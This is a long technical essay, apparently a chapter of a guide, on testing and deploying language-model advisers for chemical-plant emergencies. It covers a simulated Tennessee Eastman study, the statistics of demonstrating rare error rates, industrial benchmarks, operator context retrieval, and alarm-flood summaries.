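The objection is right that if trials show operators make fewer dangerous errors with the AI than without it, the company would need a good reason not to use it, since HSE expects companies to take reasonable steps to reduce risk. But the accident limit stays the same. If the AI halved the operators' error rate from 1% to 0.5%, the plant in the example would have one accident in 400 years instead of one in 200. The plant would still need a SIL 3 trip to reach 1 in 10,000.

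## Measuring how often the AI is wrong

A plant that sets a limit such as 0.0004 on dangerous errors must then test whether an AI system meets it. In Alhazmi's simulation study, one of the few tests of a language model on plant emergencies, all 39 runs succeeded. Showing that a system meets the 0.0004 limit would take nearly 200 times as many runs without a failure.

### Alhazmi's simulated plant

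The plant is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation that control engineers have long used to compare their methods. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, which is a column that purifies the product. The plant shuts down automatically if the reactor goes above 3,000 kilopascals or 175°C, or if one of three vessels gets too full or too empty.

Alhazmi prepared 13 scenarios. Five contain disturbances that the basic control system can handle, so the right response is to leave the plant alone. In another five, the reactor pressure rises until the plant trips unless someone steps in. The remaining three require a change of product grade that basic control cannot follow. He ran each scenario three times with different random measurement noise, for 39 runs of up to 48 simulated hours. Before using any language model, he adjusted the disturbances so that the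 plant tripped in all 15 pressure runs under basic control but in none under a more advanced control scheme designed by engineers, which meant each emergency had a known solution.

The software called the language model when an alarm sounded and otherwise every two hours, up to 12 times in a run. At each call the model chose one action and one diagnosis from a list of twelve diagnoses. It could change a target within set limits, switch on either of two ready-made control functions, start one of four prepared procedures, do nothing or order a shutdown. It could not move a valve directly. A validator then checked the proposal against fixed limits. For changes of target or control function, it also simulated the next six hours. If the validator rejected a proposal, the model could revise it once.

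Alhazmi tested three models, one of them at two levels of effort, meaning how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Configuration | Runs within limits, of 39 | Trips | Runs with the right cause named at least once | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control alone | 24 | 15 | – | – |
| Engineers' advanced control | 39 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort (main configuration) | 39 | 0 | 33 | $2.32 |
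| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 38 | 1 | 32 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 2 | 30 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 0 | 29 | $0.07 |

The differences between the four AI configurations are too small to rank them. All four did better than basic control, and none did measurably worse than the engineers' scheme at avoiding trips. In the pressure runs, the main configuration fed the reactor about 19% less of one reactant than the engineers' scheme did, which reduced production but widened the safety margin.

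### Three trips and 42 needless actions

The four configurations tripped the plant in 3 of 156 runs, each time in a different way.

Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort caused one trip in the hardest scenario, where the mix of reactants went wrong while the plant was running above its normal rate. The model misdiagnosed the fault as a sticking valve, switched on the wrong control function and kept correcting targets. The disturbance continued, and the stripper filled until the plant tripped after 11.6 hours. At high effort, the same model with the same noise identified the faulty mix, switched on the function that corrects it and cut production in stages, and the plant ran for the full 48 hours. Alhazmi treats this as a single case and does not claim to have measured the effect of effort.

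GLM-5.2 caused another trip in a scenario that needed no action. The feed was varying at random and basic control was handling the variation, but the model diagnosed several faults at once. It switched on both control functions, cut production and changed targets until the stripper drained and the plant tripped at 16.5 hours.

In the remaining case, GLM-5.2 diagnosed the problem correctly and switched on the right function. It then wrongly changed its diagnosis to the loss of a feed, and its corrections for that fault overfilled the stripper.

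The validator had approved every action that led to these trips. It checked each action separately over six hours, but the harm built up over a longer series of individually acceptable steps. Its simulator was also not given the true disturbance, so it could predict that a harmful action would be safe.

Needless action was much more common than tripping. The model intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that required no action, and in 41 of those 42 it did no serious harm. That is reassuring about this plant, which tolerates a good deal of interference, but a plant with less margin might not tolerate as much.

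The fixed rule table also prevented all 15 trips, using generic rules such as cutting production when the pressure becomes critical. These rules worked because switching on control functions that the basic system had left off was enough to solve each of these emergencies. The 39 out of 39 result is therefore weak evidence that a language model can find a remedy nobody has prepared.

Alhazmi also repeated the main configuration's 39 runs without the six-hour simulation check, and then without any validator. The plant stayed within its limits every time. He concludes that the good decisions came from the model itself. The evidence supports this for the main configuration, because the validator had rejected only three proposals in the original runs, all at or just beyond a fixed limit, and carrying them out made no difference to the outcome. But he did not repeat the test with the other configurations,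 for which the validator had rejected 10, 13 and 27 proposals. The model was also still restricted to the same list of actions, so the test does not show what it would do with free access to the valves.

The study has other limits, most of which Alhazmi states. He used one simulated plant and did not compare the AI with human operators. He did not simulate faulty sensors or valves, although these are among the hardest problems for anyone who depends on instruments. His employer, SABIC, has an interest in automation, but he declares no competing interests and has published the code and scenarios so that others can check them.

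### What 39 faultless runs prove

An AI that makes an error with probability e gets through n independent tests without one with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5%, a faultless result is strong evidence that the true error rate is lower than e. The highest rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is therefore

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 39 faultless runs, the exact formula gives 7.4%, or about one run in 14. An AI with that failure rate would have a 5% chance of producing Alhazmi's result by luck.

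Even the 7.4% upper limit is optimistic, because it assumes that all 39 runs are independent. Three runs of one scenario differ only in measurement noise, so a model that gets one right will probably get all three right. *LaplaceDiag* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis on the same simulated plant, tested three versions of a trained model on 83 recordings and likewise does not count the 249 results as independent. If Alhazmi's repeats added no information, he would have 13 tests, and the upper limit would be about 21%.

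The upper limit on the AI's failure rate also depends on which runs count as tests. Basic control alone would have kept the plant within its limits in 24 of the runs, so only the 15 pressure runs test whether the AI can prevent a trip. The AI succeeded in all 15, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%. Those 15 runs come from five scenarios, and if each scenario counts as a single test, the limit rises to 45%.

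A run can also include more than one recommendation. The main configuration took about 99 actions in its 39 runs, and some of them may have been wrong without causing a trip. Nobody judged each recommendation separately, so the study can't give a rate of dangerous errors per recommendation.

The number of tests rises quickly as the limit gets stricter:

| Error rate to rule out | Faultless independent cases needed | Time at 50 decisions a year |
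|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 74 | 1.5 years |
| 0.004 | 748 | 15 years |
| 0.0004 | 7,488 | 150 years |
| 0.000004 | about 750,000 | 15,000 years |

If the system makes one error during the test, showing that its error rate is no higher than 0.0004 takes about 11,900 cases instead of about 7,500. Even a system with a true error rate of 0.0001, a quarter of the allowed rate, would have only a 47% chance of getting through 7,488 cases without an error.

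Software engineers met this barrier long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a tester may believe about a program after watching it run without failure for a time t₀. For a tester who starts with no opinion about the program, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

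A system that has run for some number of hours without an error has an even chance of lasting as long again. The same rule can be applied to decisions. After 39 decisions without an error, the chance of getting through the next 50 without one is 39/(39 + 50), or 44%. After 7,500, it is over 99%.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the same period, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered aircraft software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

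Correcting errors as they appear does not remove the problem. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system in which seven times as much testing lengthened the average time between failures less than threefold. The frequent faults appear early, and those that remain are rare and slow to find. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it has not is to run the software for a long time again. The same applies when a supplier replaces a language model with a newer version. Unless the plant has good evidence that the two versions behave alike, the count of faultless cases starts again from zero.

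### Can a plant avoid waiting 150 years?

Simulation can shorten testing when software makes decisions infrequently. Butler and Finelli's million years of testing applies to software that makes ten decisions a second. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same standard requires 1.3 years of testing. An AI adviser that handles 50 dangerous situations a year receives inputs even less often. At the prices Alhazmi paid, 7,500 runs with his main configuration would cost about $17,400.

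Money and computer time are therefore no longer the main obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after two decades and agreed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. The doubt is now whether the simulator behaves like the plant and whether the program that marks the answers is right. If the marking is wrong in one case in 1,000, the test cannot be used to determine whether the AI is wrong in one case in 2,500. A plant would also need thousands of distinct, realistic emergencies. Running Alhazmi's 13 scenarios 577 times each would produce 7,501 runs but cover only 13 situations.

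A tester can use fewer cases by concentrating on the situations where dangerous errors are most likely. Suppose these errors occur only when an instrument is faulty, which is true of 2% of decisions. An overall limit of 0.0004 then allows a dangerous error rate of 0.02 in those decisions, and 150 faulty-instrument cases without a dangerous error are enough to show that the AI meets it. This saving depends on the assumption that the other 98% of decisions are safe. If the plant reserved half of the overall limit for those decisions, it would need about 15,000 ordinary cases without a dangerous error to show that the AI stays within that half.

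A steel beam that carries ten tonnes will also carry five. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no such guarantee for software, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than under general strain. GLM-5.2, for example, handled most of the real emergencies but tripped the plant in a scenario that required no action. Targeted testing is an excellent way to find errors, but it gives an overall error rate only if engineers know how often each kind of situation occurs and test the easy ones too.

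Prior evidence can help as well, though less than suppliers might hope. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its earlier projects. For someone who starts with no opinion, the probability that the next project succeeds is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successful installations, the estimated probability that the next one will succeed is 11/12, or about 92%, and this holds only if the new plant resembles the other ten. Adding a long faultless test to a good record strengthens the case, but only modestly in one analysis. A short test can justify very high confidence only if the tester was almost convinced beforehand.

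Plants can collect decisions faster by pooling their experience. Ten plants shadow running the same version of an AI, recording its output without showing it to operators, would together collect 500 relevant decisions a year and reach 7,500 in 15 years. Pooling works only to the extent that the plants are alike. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one site to another.

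The most practical response is to claim less reliability for the AI. If a better trip allows the plant to accept an error rate of 0.004, the test shrinks to about 750 cases, which is feasible with a good simulator and a team of experienced engineers to write the cases. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this approach of designing the rest of the system so that nobody has to rely on extremely dependable software. They cite, as an example, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked.

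In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that the failure rate anyone can prove for software depends on the system and the evidence available, and that 1 in 10,000 is not the general limit other engineers have taken it to be. They argued that a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are easier to assess than air traffic control. A language model is at the difficult end of that range. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but accepts that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

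### How models do on industrial questions

Current models often make mistakes on questions about industrial equipment. If a model is often wrong, it hardly matters whether a test has 39 cases or 7,500.

*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 language models on 6,690 multiple-choice questions about maintenance. Each question described a piece of equipment and the sensor readings that had set off an alert, and the model had to choose the appropriate inspection or repair. The questions came from 118 rules written by experts, mostly for heating and cooling equipment in buildings, so they are more relevant to a factory's utilities than to its main process.

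The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73.6% on questions with four possible answers. Nine practitioners averaged 45%, and on a small sample of questions that none of them could answer, leading models got 10 out of 12 right. This is good evidence that a model can provide information that people who work with the equipment don't have. But when the questions had ten possible answers, the best model's score fell to 59.8%, and on pumps and cooling towers it was below 35%. In some questions, the conditions were reversed, for example from a temperature above a limit to one below it, so that the original answer no longer made sense. The best model still chose that answer 63% of the time. This result is more worrying for a plant than the overall score, because a model that recognises a familiar alert can miss the detail that makes the usual response dangerous.

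DiagnosticIQ also shows how a large test can contain little evidence. About 44 questions came from each rule, and a model that got one of them right tended to get the others right. Statisticians correct for this with

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of questions per rule and ρ measures how alike the answers within a rule are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 44 and ρ = 0.896, the 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant action are worth about 130 independent ones. With so few, De Silva and colleagues could not separate the leading models. If Alhazmi's three repeats were equally alike, his 39 runs would be worth 14.

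Training a model on industrial questions can raise its score without making it dependable. Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, trained a small open model to match equipment failures with the sensors that would reveal them. It answered 55% of the test questions correctly before training and 88% afterwards. When they reworded the questions and shuffled the answers, the trained model's score fell to about 40%. They had drawn the training and test questions at random from one collection, which probably inflated the 88% score. Larger models may lose less accuracy, but the comparison shows why a plant should write its own test cases and keep them from the supplier.

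Newer language models have also been tested on the Tennessee Eastman plant, and they were less accurate than a conventional statistical model. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, asked seven language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to assign each of 150 simulated runs to one of six classes. On average they were right 64.67% of the time, compared with 83.33% for the statistical model, which was trained on other runs of the same plant. When Kim also gave the language models the statistical model's answers, they were right 77.43% of the time, so an operator would have done better to read those answers directly.

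The language models failed mostly by not using correct answers from the statistical model. In 295 cases the statistical model was right and the language model, working alone, was wrong. The language model kept a wrong answer in 140 of them. In the 99 cases where only the language model was right, it switched to a wrong answer in only 15. Choosing the correct answer whenever either model had it would have scored 92.76%, so the language models were right in some cases that the statistical model got wrong. Adding the statistical model improved the language model by 12.8 percentage points, but a supplier who reports only such an improvement leaves out the comparison with the tool alone.

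Kim's 64.67% is far below Alhazmi's 15 correct diagnoses in 15 pressure runs, although the plant is the same. Alhazmi's models could query a simulator and had up to 12 attempts per run, and a run counted as correct if any attempt was right. Kim's had one attempt and a summary of the data. Alhazmi also reports consistently lower accuracy when only the last diagnosis in a run counts.

### Asking the same question again

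An average score doesn't show whether an AI system fails the same cases every time or different ones each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as the degree to which a system either always succeeds or always fails when it repeats a task under identical conditions. Consistent errors are easier to find in testing, and a plant can add rules against them, while occasional errors may not appear until the system is in use.

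AI models often get a task right on some attempts and wrong on others. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the model Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once, but only 12 every time. These were general tasks for AI agents, not plant emergencies, but a supplier who tested each task once could have reported some of the 12 inconsistent results as successes. Kim had to ask every question twice before adding any advice, because a model's answer to the same question can change even with its randomness set to zero.

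Rewording has a similar effect. In a version of DiagnosticIQ that changed the wording or the order of the answers, the best of the leading models answered only 51.5% of questions correctly both before and after the change, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 48%. Operators on different shifts will describe the same fault in different words, so a plant should test several descriptions of each case and count the case as passed only if every answer is safe.

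The rarer the error a plant wants to find, the more repeats it needs. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question one time in 20, three repeats have a 14% chance of revealing it, and 59 repeats have a 95% chance. *Agentic4PDM* (2026) reports three runs of its fault-diagnosis system and notes that these do not establish how much the scores would vary over more runs. Alhazmi drew only one answer from the model at each decision point, so his study does not separately measure how much the model's answers vary between repeats.

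METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes a related measure for general tasks. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The gap between the two shows how much shorter tasks must be for the model to be more reliable. A plant cannot use either figure to identify tasks that the model would complete 99.96% of the time.

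### Five errors to count separately

Measuring how often the AI is wrong takes more than one error rate, because errors differ in their effects on the plant and in how often they have a chance to occur. A model can avoid recommending needless actions by never recommending anything, or avoid missing hazards by always recommending a shutdown.

| Error | When to count it | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Missed hazard | The AI gives no warning, or reports that all is well, when someone needs to act | Cases that need action |
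| Wrong cause | The diagnosis that the operator would act on is wrong | Cases with a known fault |
| Wrong action | The advice makes the plant less safe or leaves the hazard in place | Cases that need action |
| Needless action | The AI recommends a change when the plant would recover without one | Cases that need no action |
| Late advice | The advice is right, but the operator no longer has time to carry it out | Cases that need action |

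A score that records only trips makes it easy to overlook missed problems. In one of Alhazmi's grade changes, the model did nothing in all three runs because its data summary lacked one figure. The product ended up far from the ordered grade, but the runs counted as successes because the plant stayed within its safety limits. Nobody was in danger in those runs, but failing to act on a leak or a blocked vent could be fatal.

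A wrong diagnosis can still lead to the right action, and the rule table saved the plant 13 times without naming the fault. But a wrong diagnosis matters because the operator may send someone to repair the wrong equipment. A correct diagnosis also sometimes comes with harmful advice, so the tester should mark the diagnosis and the action separately. The tester should also judge the whole series of actions as well as each step, because the validator had approved every step that led to Alhazmi's three trips.

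Needless action may be the hardest error to judge. It was usually harmless in the simulation, and a plant might reasonably accept more of it to miss fewer hazards. But every change takes some of the operator's attention, and some changes, such as dumping a batch, are irreversible. The plant should count needless irreversible changes as dangerous errors.

Most experiments do not measure whether advice arrives in time. Alhazmi's simulation applied each accepted action three minutes after the call, however long the model actually took. The reflux pump described earlier leaves less than five minutes between detection and trip, so a three-minute delay would be tight and a six-minute delay would make the advice useless. A plant should measure the full time from the first abnormal reading to the operator's completed action, and count advice that arrives too late to change the outcome as missing.

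Separate counts also require more test cases. Suppose a plant runs 300 cases, of which 240 need action and 60 do not, and the AI makes no errors. The limit is about 1.2% for missed hazards but about 5% for needless actions. To be 95% confident in all five limits at once, the plant needs 99% confidence in each, which raises the 3 in the 3/n rule to 4.6.

Both Alhazmi and Kim fixed their scoring rules before the main runs. A plant should do the same and have its own engineers write down which answers would be dangerous in each case. Otherwise, a supplier with a disappointing result can argue afterwards that a wrong action was merely unnecessary.

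## Giving the operator the context of a decision

Some dangerous errors begin before the AI gives any advice, because neither the model nor the operator has a fact that should change the decision. An operator answering an alarm has to gather such facts from several computer systems, paper records and colleagues, often within minutes. Software can do this much faster. Gathering facts is probably the least risky job a plant can give to AI, though it can still go badly wrong.

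### Nine things to know before acting

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* asks that every alarm be relevant to the operator, have a defined response and sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. That response is defined for a plant in its usual condition, so the operator also needs to know the plant's current condition to judge whether the response is suitable.

| What the operator needs | Where it comes from | How it can change the decision |
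|---|---|---|
| Margin to each limit | Live readings and the list of alarm and trip settings | The closest limit may not be the one that set off the alarm |
| Time to reach the limit | The margin and the recent rate of change | There may or may not be time for another check |
| Trend | Stored readings | A high reading that is already falling may need no action |
| Valves already fully open or shut | Control system | The automatic loop has nothing more to give |
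| Recent actions and their effect | Event log and stored readings | An earlier correction may still be taking effect |
| Equipment out for maintenance | Maintenance system | The usual standby may be in pieces |
| Active work permits | Permit register | People may be working beside the equipment |
| The last shift's notes | Shift log | A colleague may have seen the same fault hours ago |
| The procedure in force | Document control system | The remembered procedure may be out of date |

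A work permit authorises a maintenance job in writing and states the precautions it requires. When a reflux pump fails, starting the standby pump is normally the right response. But if fitters have opened the standby pump for repair, which no sensor on the column would show, starting it could spray hot solvent over them.

The summary Alhazmi gave his language model covered the first five rows. It also showed whether the plant had responded as predicted to each recent action, and projected the main readings forward assuming nobody changed anything. He built the summary entirely from measured signals in a simulation without fitters, permits or shift changes, so his results don't show how well a model would use the last four rows.

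Even displaying a valve position takes care, because the control-room screen may show only what the control system has requested. In their simulator, Vyas and Mercangöz distinguish four versions of each signal: the basic control system's request, the request after any change by the operator, the command after the safety instrumented system has intervened, and what the equipment actually delivers. When a valve sticks, only what the equipment delivers is wrong, and an operator who sees only the request will believe that the valve has moved.

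A machine shop needs a different list. For the titanium rotor blades described earlier, it would include tool wear and the latest corrections to the tool's path. The time left before reaching a limit matters less if the operator can stop the machine between cuts.

### Time to the limit

In the earlier example, the pressure in a column was 1.20 bar and rising by 0.01 bar a minute, with a trip limit of 1.35 bar. Dividing the margin by the rate of change gave 15 minutes to reach the limit. This figure is less exact than it looks, because the software has to estimate the rate from readings that fluctuate.

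Suppose each reading has a random error of about 0.01 bar and the software takes one every half minute. It fits a straight line through the recent readings, and the slope of the line is the rate. The typical error of the slope, called its standard error, is

SE = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where s is the typical error of one reading, tᵢ is the time of each reading and t̄ is their average time. A longer stretch of data makes the sum larger and the error smaller. The table takes a fitted rate of 0.01 bar a minute and allows two standard errors either way, which covers about 95% of cases if the errors are independent.

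| Data used | Standard error (bar a minute) | Plausible rate (bar a minute) | Time to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes, 5 readings | 0.0063 | −0.003 to 0.023 | 7 minutes to never |
| 5 minutes, 11 readings | 0.0019 | 0.006 to 0.014 | 11 to 24 minutes |
| 10 minutes, 21 readings | 0.0007 | 0.009 to 0.011 | 13 to 18 minutes |

With two minutes of data, the software cannot determine whether the pressure is rising. Ten minutes of data give a much better estimate, but only if the pressure has been rising steadily throughout. If it started to rise three minutes ago, a line fitted to all ten minutes includes seven minutes of flat readings and underestimates the rate. Alhazmi's summary used the last four hours of readings. That was reasonable for one of his scenarios, in which the plant tripped about three hours after the first alarm when the operator had no help. Such a long window would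 be useless for a pump failure that trips the plant in seven minutes.

His software reports a reading as "stable" if it is moving away from the limit or its rate of change is smaller than the standard error. This prevents false precision, but it gives the same label to a steady reading and one whose movement is hidden by noise. If two minutes of data gave a rate of 0.006 bar a minute, the display would show "stable", although the pressure could plausibly reach the limit in 8 minutes. "No clear trend yet, possibly 8 minutes to the limit" would be more accurate.

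A plant should show the operator the range of predicted times until a reading reaches its limit, and plan for the earliest. If the range is 11 to 24 minutes and a remedy takes four minutes to work, the operator has about seven minutes to decide. A reading that is accelerating toward its limit will reach it sooner than a straight-line projection predicts.

### Searching documents or following connections

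The other half of the table comes from records. A general language model has no information about a particular plant's pumps until software adds the plant's records to its input.

The common method is to search documents. The software cuts manuals, procedures and logs into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way, picks the passages with the closest numbers and passes them to the model. This works well when one passage holds the answer, such as the highest temperature a pump can take.

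Search works less well when the answer lies in the connections between records. Suppose pump P-201A fails, P-201B is its standby, and a permit covers the valve that feeds P-201B. The permit may not mention P-201A, so a search for P-201A can miss it. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for a knowledge graph, which represents the plant as a network. Each node is a thing, such as a pump, an alarm or a limit, and each link is a relation, such as "is the standby for". Engineers can fill the graph from piping diagrams, interlock lists, charts of what each trip shuts down, operating limits and maintenance records. The software then follows the links from the failed pump to its standby and on to the permit.

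Vyas and Mercangöz's graph of the acetone plant has 680 nodes and 1,157 relations. A search starts from the three most likely diagnoses, the active alarms, any failed pumps, the control loops at the end of their range, and the signals that deviate most. It collects everything one link away in either direction, then adds the actions that affect the equipment it has found. For a failed reflux pump, the search returns the standby pump and the command to start it.

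Limiting the search to one link keeps the result short, but it would miss a permit two links away unless the search also started from another node near the permit. A wrong diagnosis leads the search to records about the wrong equipment, although also starting from the alarms and failed pumps partly protects against this, because they don't depend on the diagnosis. The graph holds 16 kinds of fault, while the simulator can produce 18, and a real plant can produce far more than anyone has listed.

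A model can have the right records and still make the wrong decision. Vyas and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on a simulated mixing unit with four tanks, using five kinds of fault and ten runs for each. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs and the older GPT-4o-mini in 41. Neither model left out a pump or valve that its plan required, which suggests that the graph supplied the necessary facts. But when the main pump was losing performance, GPT-4o-mini often switched it on anyway, in addition to the correct equipment. When a sensor failed, it sometimes chose a bypass although the normal route still worked. All the runs used the graph, so they do not compare it with a document search, and the case for graphs, though plausible, rests mainly on argument.

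A plant will probably want both links and text. Links are good for fixed relations, but a shift note such as "P-201B runs hot after ten minutes" is easier to find as text.

### Old procedures, wrong tags and missing notes

Both kinds of search depend on up-to-date records. An old procedure usually shares most of its wording with its replacement, so a search by meaning ranks the two almost equally and may return the old one. The plant can prevent this by removing superseded versions before the search begins. A harder problem is a procedure that is officially in force but describes pipework that engineers have since changed.

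Equipment tags cause a different problem. P-201A and P-201B differ by one letter and appear in nearly identical sentences, but confusing them could send a fitter to a running pump. Software should match tags exactly, not by similarity. Even exact matching fails if two systems use different names for the same pump. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a group within Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists inconsistent naming as a common fault of alarm systems, particularly those that plants have expanded or modified over the years. In a graph, one wrong tag can attach a pump to the wrong standby, and every later search will repeat the mistake.

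Missing notes are the hardest failure to detect, because a search can find nothing when there was no problem, when nobody recorded the problem, or when the software could not reach the log. The display should distinguish "no open permits, register checked at 02:14" from "permit register unavailable". For shift notes, it can only report that it found no entry, which is weak evidence that nothing happened.

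Some of the context an operator needs was never recorded. In the Newsweek opinion piece *AI manufacturing must start with workers*, the consultant Holmes (2026) points out that a searchable manual cannot hold everything an experienced worker knows, and recommends giving senior staff time to explain exceptions and document past decisions. In his example, a factory operator uses AI to gather instructions and old maintenance notes about a recurring fault, then has to check whether they apply to the machine as it is now. The operator can do this only if the software shows where each record came from. Holmes's advice is sensible, but he offers no measurements to support it.

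If each of the nine items in the summary were right 98% of the time and their errors were independent, all nine would be right only 83% of the time. A plant should therefore test retrieval separately from advice, for example by putting an outdated procedure or an open permit in a test case and checking what the software returns.

### One missing figure

Alhazmi directly tested what happens when a summary leaves something out. He used his three scenarios with a change of product grade, which is the share of one component in the product. The model can make this change only by switching on a prepared control function. The summary gave the margin and the time left for each safety limit, but only the target and the measurement for the product grade.

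With that summary, the model corrected the grade in 6 of 9 runs. The three failures were all in one scenario, where the target fell from 54 to 40 mol% (percent of molecules). The model took no action, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points from its target. Alhazmi then added the difference between target and measurement to the summary and changed nothing else. The model corrected the grade in all 9 runs, and the average error fell from 4.8 to 0.3 percentage points.

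The added figure was the difference between the two numbers, so it contained no new information. The model also handled the same drop from 54% to 40% without the extra figure when a disturbance hit the plant at the same time. Perhaps the disturbance triggered a closer check, but the test cannot confirm that.

Alhazmi concludes that the content of the summary was the limiting factor. The evidence from these runs supports him, though the whole improvement came from one scenario repeated three times. The test also used a model, not people. An experienced operator might notice at a glance that 54 is far from 40, or might miss it on a crowded screen. A cautious designer would calculate every difference that matters, for product targets as well as safety limits, because doing so takes almost no effort.

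### Too many alarms

Showing operators more information to fill a gap can give them more than they can handle, as refineries have learned. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to HSE's full investigation report, the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before the explosion, or about one every two and a half seconds.

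HSE's summary of the case, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists other problems besides the number of alarms: a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it open, and screens that gave no overview of the process. Staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. These faults made each other worse. If liquid enters a vessel and cannot leave because a valve is shut, a screen that shows inflow beside outflow will reveal the problem even if the valve's own indicator is wrong. Without such a screen, the operators had to work out the cause from alarms that were arriving too fast to read.

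Current guidance sets limits on how often alarms should sound. The IChemE Safety Centre collects these figures for one operator's console:

| Measure | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, stable plant | About 1 | About 2 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes, upset plant | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in alarm flood | Under 1% | Up to 2.5% | Over 2.5% |

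An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target alarm rate for a stable plant is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the reading recover. At Milford Haven, alarms arrived at about 25 times the target rate for an upset. At Toledo, 28 years later, 281 alarms arrived in ten minutes, which was 28 times that target.

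The Safety Centre took these figures from two alarm standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, and from the third edition of EEMUA's industry guide, *Alarm Systems*, which is now in its fourth edition (2024). HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the European version of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice. The Safety Centre says the figures suit large process plants with a central control room, and other industries should adjust them. A machine shop, where each operator watches a few machines and can stop them, could reasonably set its own figures.

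Even ten alarms in ten minutes is demanding. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, operators can handle that rate only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple. Many plants have struggled to meet even the easier target for stable running. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), an industry consortium's survey of 37 operator consoles, found that about a third met it. The survey is old, but Toledo shows that alarm floods still happen.

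AI could help by grouping the alarms that come from one fault. The Safety Centre warns that in a bad alarm flood, operators tend to give up on the alarms and look for the cause in other ways. A good summary would give them one such way. But adding AI messages to the existing alarms would only increase the operators' load, so a plant should count each message that needs their attention towards the alarm rate.

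### A summary that leaves out the decisive fact

Summarizing an alarm flood means leaving alarms out, which can be more dangerous than the flood itself. If a screen shows only 10 of 281 alarms, the decisive one may be among the 271 left out, and a tidy summary does not show that anything is missing. A full list at least includes the decisive alarm, so an operator who suspects a particular vessel can look for it.

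The risk of omitting something important is greatest in an emergency, when there is the most to leave out. Alhazmi's software limits the length of its summary, and during an alarm flood it drops items in a fixed order of priority. This is predictable and easy to test, but somebody has to set the order in advance, and they may not rank the decisive fact in a rare accident highly. At Toledo, liquid filled a drum that normally held only vapour. A summary that ranked readings by how often they had mattered before might have left out that drum's liquid level first.

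Ordinary software should fill a fixed set of fields that a language model cannot remove, including the closest limits, valves at the end of their range, open permits and equipment out of service. The model may add an explanation. Letting the model choose what to show would avoid a fixed order, but it could then omit different things each time. The display should also count what it has left out, as in "31 other alarms, 4 of them high priority", and let the operator open the full list with one action.

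Engineers can test the system's summaries for omissions using records of past accidents. They mark the facts that would have changed the decision, then check whether the summary includes them. Counting the missing facts is more useful than asking operators whether the summary reads well, because a fluent summary can still omit a critical fact.

### A message for one alarm

The following message responds to a high-pressure alarm on the acetone column at 02:14. The trip limit comes from Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, and the other entries are fictional.

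| Entry | Kind | Source and time |
|---|---|---|
| Column pressure is 1.20 bar. The plant trips at 1.35 bar. | Measured | Pressure sensor, 02:14; current list of trip settings |
| Pressure is rising by 0.010 bar a minute. At this rate it will reach the trip limit in 11 to 24 minutes. | Calculated | Readings from 02:09 to 02:14 |
| The signal to the cooling-water valve is at 100%. The control loop cannot add more cooling. | Measured | Controller output, 02:14 |
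| The operator raised the feed by 5% at 01:30. Pressure stayed steady until about 01:54. | Recorded | Event log and stored readings |
| The condenser has probably lost cooling. For: pressure is rising with the valve signal at its maximum. Against: the cooling-water supply temperature is normal. | Inferred | AI diagnosis, 02:15 |
| Actual valve position and water flow. The temperature of the returning water would help to show whether water is flowing. | Unknown | No position or flow sensor |
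| Fitters are working beside the condenser. The standby reflux pump is out of service. | Recorded | Permit register and maintenance system, checked at 02:14 |
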